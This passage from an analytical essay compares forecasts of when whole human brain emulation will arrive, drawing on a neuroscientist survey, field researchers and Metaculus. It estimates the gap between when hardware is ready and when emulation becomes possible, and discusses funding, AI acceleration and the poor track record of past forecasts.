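These are medians, and the last row is less exact than it looks because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200. Someone who thought 2112 most likely would have had to answer 2125.

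The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent gave a 62% chance that an emulation could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, given a complete structural map of its brain and detailed recordings from the same animal. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident of a human emulation by 2200. Perhaps people had a less demanding kind of emulation in mind when they gave dates, or answered as if success were only a matter of time. Some respondents complained in written comments that the meaning of "emulation" was unclear.

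Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably didn't affect who took part. The survey is still the best evidence of what neuroscientists who don't work on emulation think, but most of them have no special knowledge of how fast microscopes or computers improve.

### What people in the field expect

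People who work on emulation give much earlier dates. According to MxSchons GmbH, faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies, bees and small fish, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. Schons expects such an emulation between 2029 and 2034. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s.

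He calls these timelines optimistic, and says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. That extends the human range to nearly 2100. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives the same three to eight years for a fly or zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. It adds little independent support, because it quotes Schons and one of his co-authors, Anton Arkhipov, who works at the institute.

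### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. By October 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their combined estimate was November 2073. Another Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), gives the range as 2042 to 2207. On that question, 434 forecasters gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

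A smaller group of 41 forecasters estimated that an hour of the first emulation's experience would cost $7,620 to run, with a range of $138 to $381,000. An emulation that expensive couldn't compete with human workers, so the central estimate suggests that the forecasters don't expect a large surplus of cheap hardware when emulation arrives, even if that is in the 2070s. They may be assuming that emulation requires simulating the brain in great detail, or that the first version will be inefficient.

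Predictions about the worm depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020), 115 forecasters gave a 33% chance that somebody would upload the worm to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists before 2030. But when the question was when a model would reproduce all of the worm's behaviour with 90% accuracy, ten forecasters estimated 2059. Metaculus' *Will a exascale volume of connectome be mapped* (2021) shows an estimate of 2063 for that same question, also from ten people. Neither date is very reliable with so few forecasters.

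### The length of the overhang

Subtracting the hardware date from the emulation date gives a rough length for the gap. The table starts from Colossus in 2024, with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s. It assumes that a simulation uses 1% of the peak, as CerebroSim did, and that the peak speed of the largest machines triples every two years, which is how fast chips have been improving.

| Level needed, in real time | Hardware ready | Gap if emulation comes in 2048 (Schons) | 2064 (Sandberg) | 2073 (Metaculus) | 2125 (survey) |
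|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, 10^18 FLOP/s | 2024 | 24 years | 40 years | 49 years | 101 years |
| Level 5, 10^22 FLOP/s | 2041 | 7 years | 23 years | 32 years | 84 years |
| Level 6, 10^25 FLOP/s | 2053 | none | 11 years | 20 years | 72 years |

The gap could last from no time to a century. If level 4 is enough, the gap has already begun, and it would last more than two decades even on Schons's optimistic date.

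The hardware dates for the more detailed levels are probably too early. Memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold every two years. If it were the limiting factor, hardware for level 5 would arrive in about 2063 instead of 2041, just before Sandberg's median date for emulation. Buying more chips would help, as long as the links between them were fast enough.

The rows and columns also aren't independent. If the brain needs level 6, researchers have more to measure as well as more to compute, so the emulation would probably come later than if level 4 were enough. The combination of level 6 and 2048 is therefore unlikely. Sandberg's date already includes many runs in which emulation had to wait for hardware, so it isn't purely an estimate of when the knowledge will be ready.

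### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasters are predicting different things. Schons's dates are for generic emulations, without any particular person's memories. The survey was about a copy that behaves just like the original. Metaculus requires a human emulation that is functioning, lasting and sane, based on direct simulation of the connectome. Forecasts of a generic human brain emulation in the late 2040s and a copy of a particular person in 2125 could therefore both be right.

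They also make different assumptions about funding. Schons's dates depend on spending about $100 million on the small animals, roughly $1 billion on the mouse and tens of billions on the human. The survey didn't specify any funding. MxSchons GmbH puts world spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year. If a human emulation cost $30 billion, it would use up sixty years of that entire budget. To pay for it by 2048, sponsors would have to spend nearly $1.4 billion a year on emulation.

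Extra money would shorten some stages much more than others. The zebrafish project behind ZAPBench has cost over $10 million since 2019, and Schons expects later ones to be much cheaper, so $100 million could pay for many and help researchers find out which details matter. But even a generous sponsor can't know how many rounds of experiments it will take to find the rules for learning. In Metaculus' *Assuming the neuronal input-output FRO is funded by 2025*, 16 forecasters considered what would happen if a dedicated organisation were funded to measure how the worm's neurons respond to one another. They gave only a 25% chance of a model before 2031 that could predict what every neuron does when one is stimulated.

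The computing industry pays for better chips regardless of neuroscience funding, so spending more on neuroscience ends an overhang sooner without changing when it begins. At level 4, where the hardware largely exists, each year saved on the neuroscience shortens the gap by a year.

AI is the hardest influence to predict. Schons expects it to speed up some stages enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on each other and on physical work with tissue. His dates therefore assume only moderate help from AI.

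Suppose instead that superintelligent AI existed tomorrow and its owners wanted an emulation. It could design the experiments and trace the neurons, but it would still have to wait for lab-grown neurons to mature. Its owners would also want to scan a mouse and check that the emulated mouse learned normally before scanning a human brain, which would destroy it. Meanwhile, somebody would have to build thousands of microscopes. If everything worked the first time, the whole project might take six months, but a year or more seems more likely.

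If superintelligence arrives within the next two decades, it will probably come before emulation, and the overhang could end soon afterwards. But in a Metaculus question that will_aldred (2024) posted, forecasters gave only a 1% chance of human mind uploading within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. AGI might be much less capable than superintelligence, and its owners might have little reason to spend billions on copying brains.

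### The track record

Hardly any of these forecasts have reached their predicted dates. The few earlier emulation forecasts that can be checked were too optimistic. Around 2011, a researcher starting a project to emulate the worm expected to finish in two or three years, and an outside observer who followed the field expected success by about 2021. Nobody has emulated the worm yet. Two informal predictions are too few to show how wrong today's are likely to be, but they were about the smallest nervous system among the proposed targets.

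Forecasts of computing power have been more accurate than forecasts of scientific knowledge, so the start of an overhang is easier to predict than its end, at least when we know how detailed the emulation must be.

The worm question on Metaculus will be settled in 2030, and Schons's forecast for small brains by 2034. His dates for the mouse and the human depend on that first success, so if nobody has convincingly emulated a fly or fish brain by 2034, those dates will have to move back.
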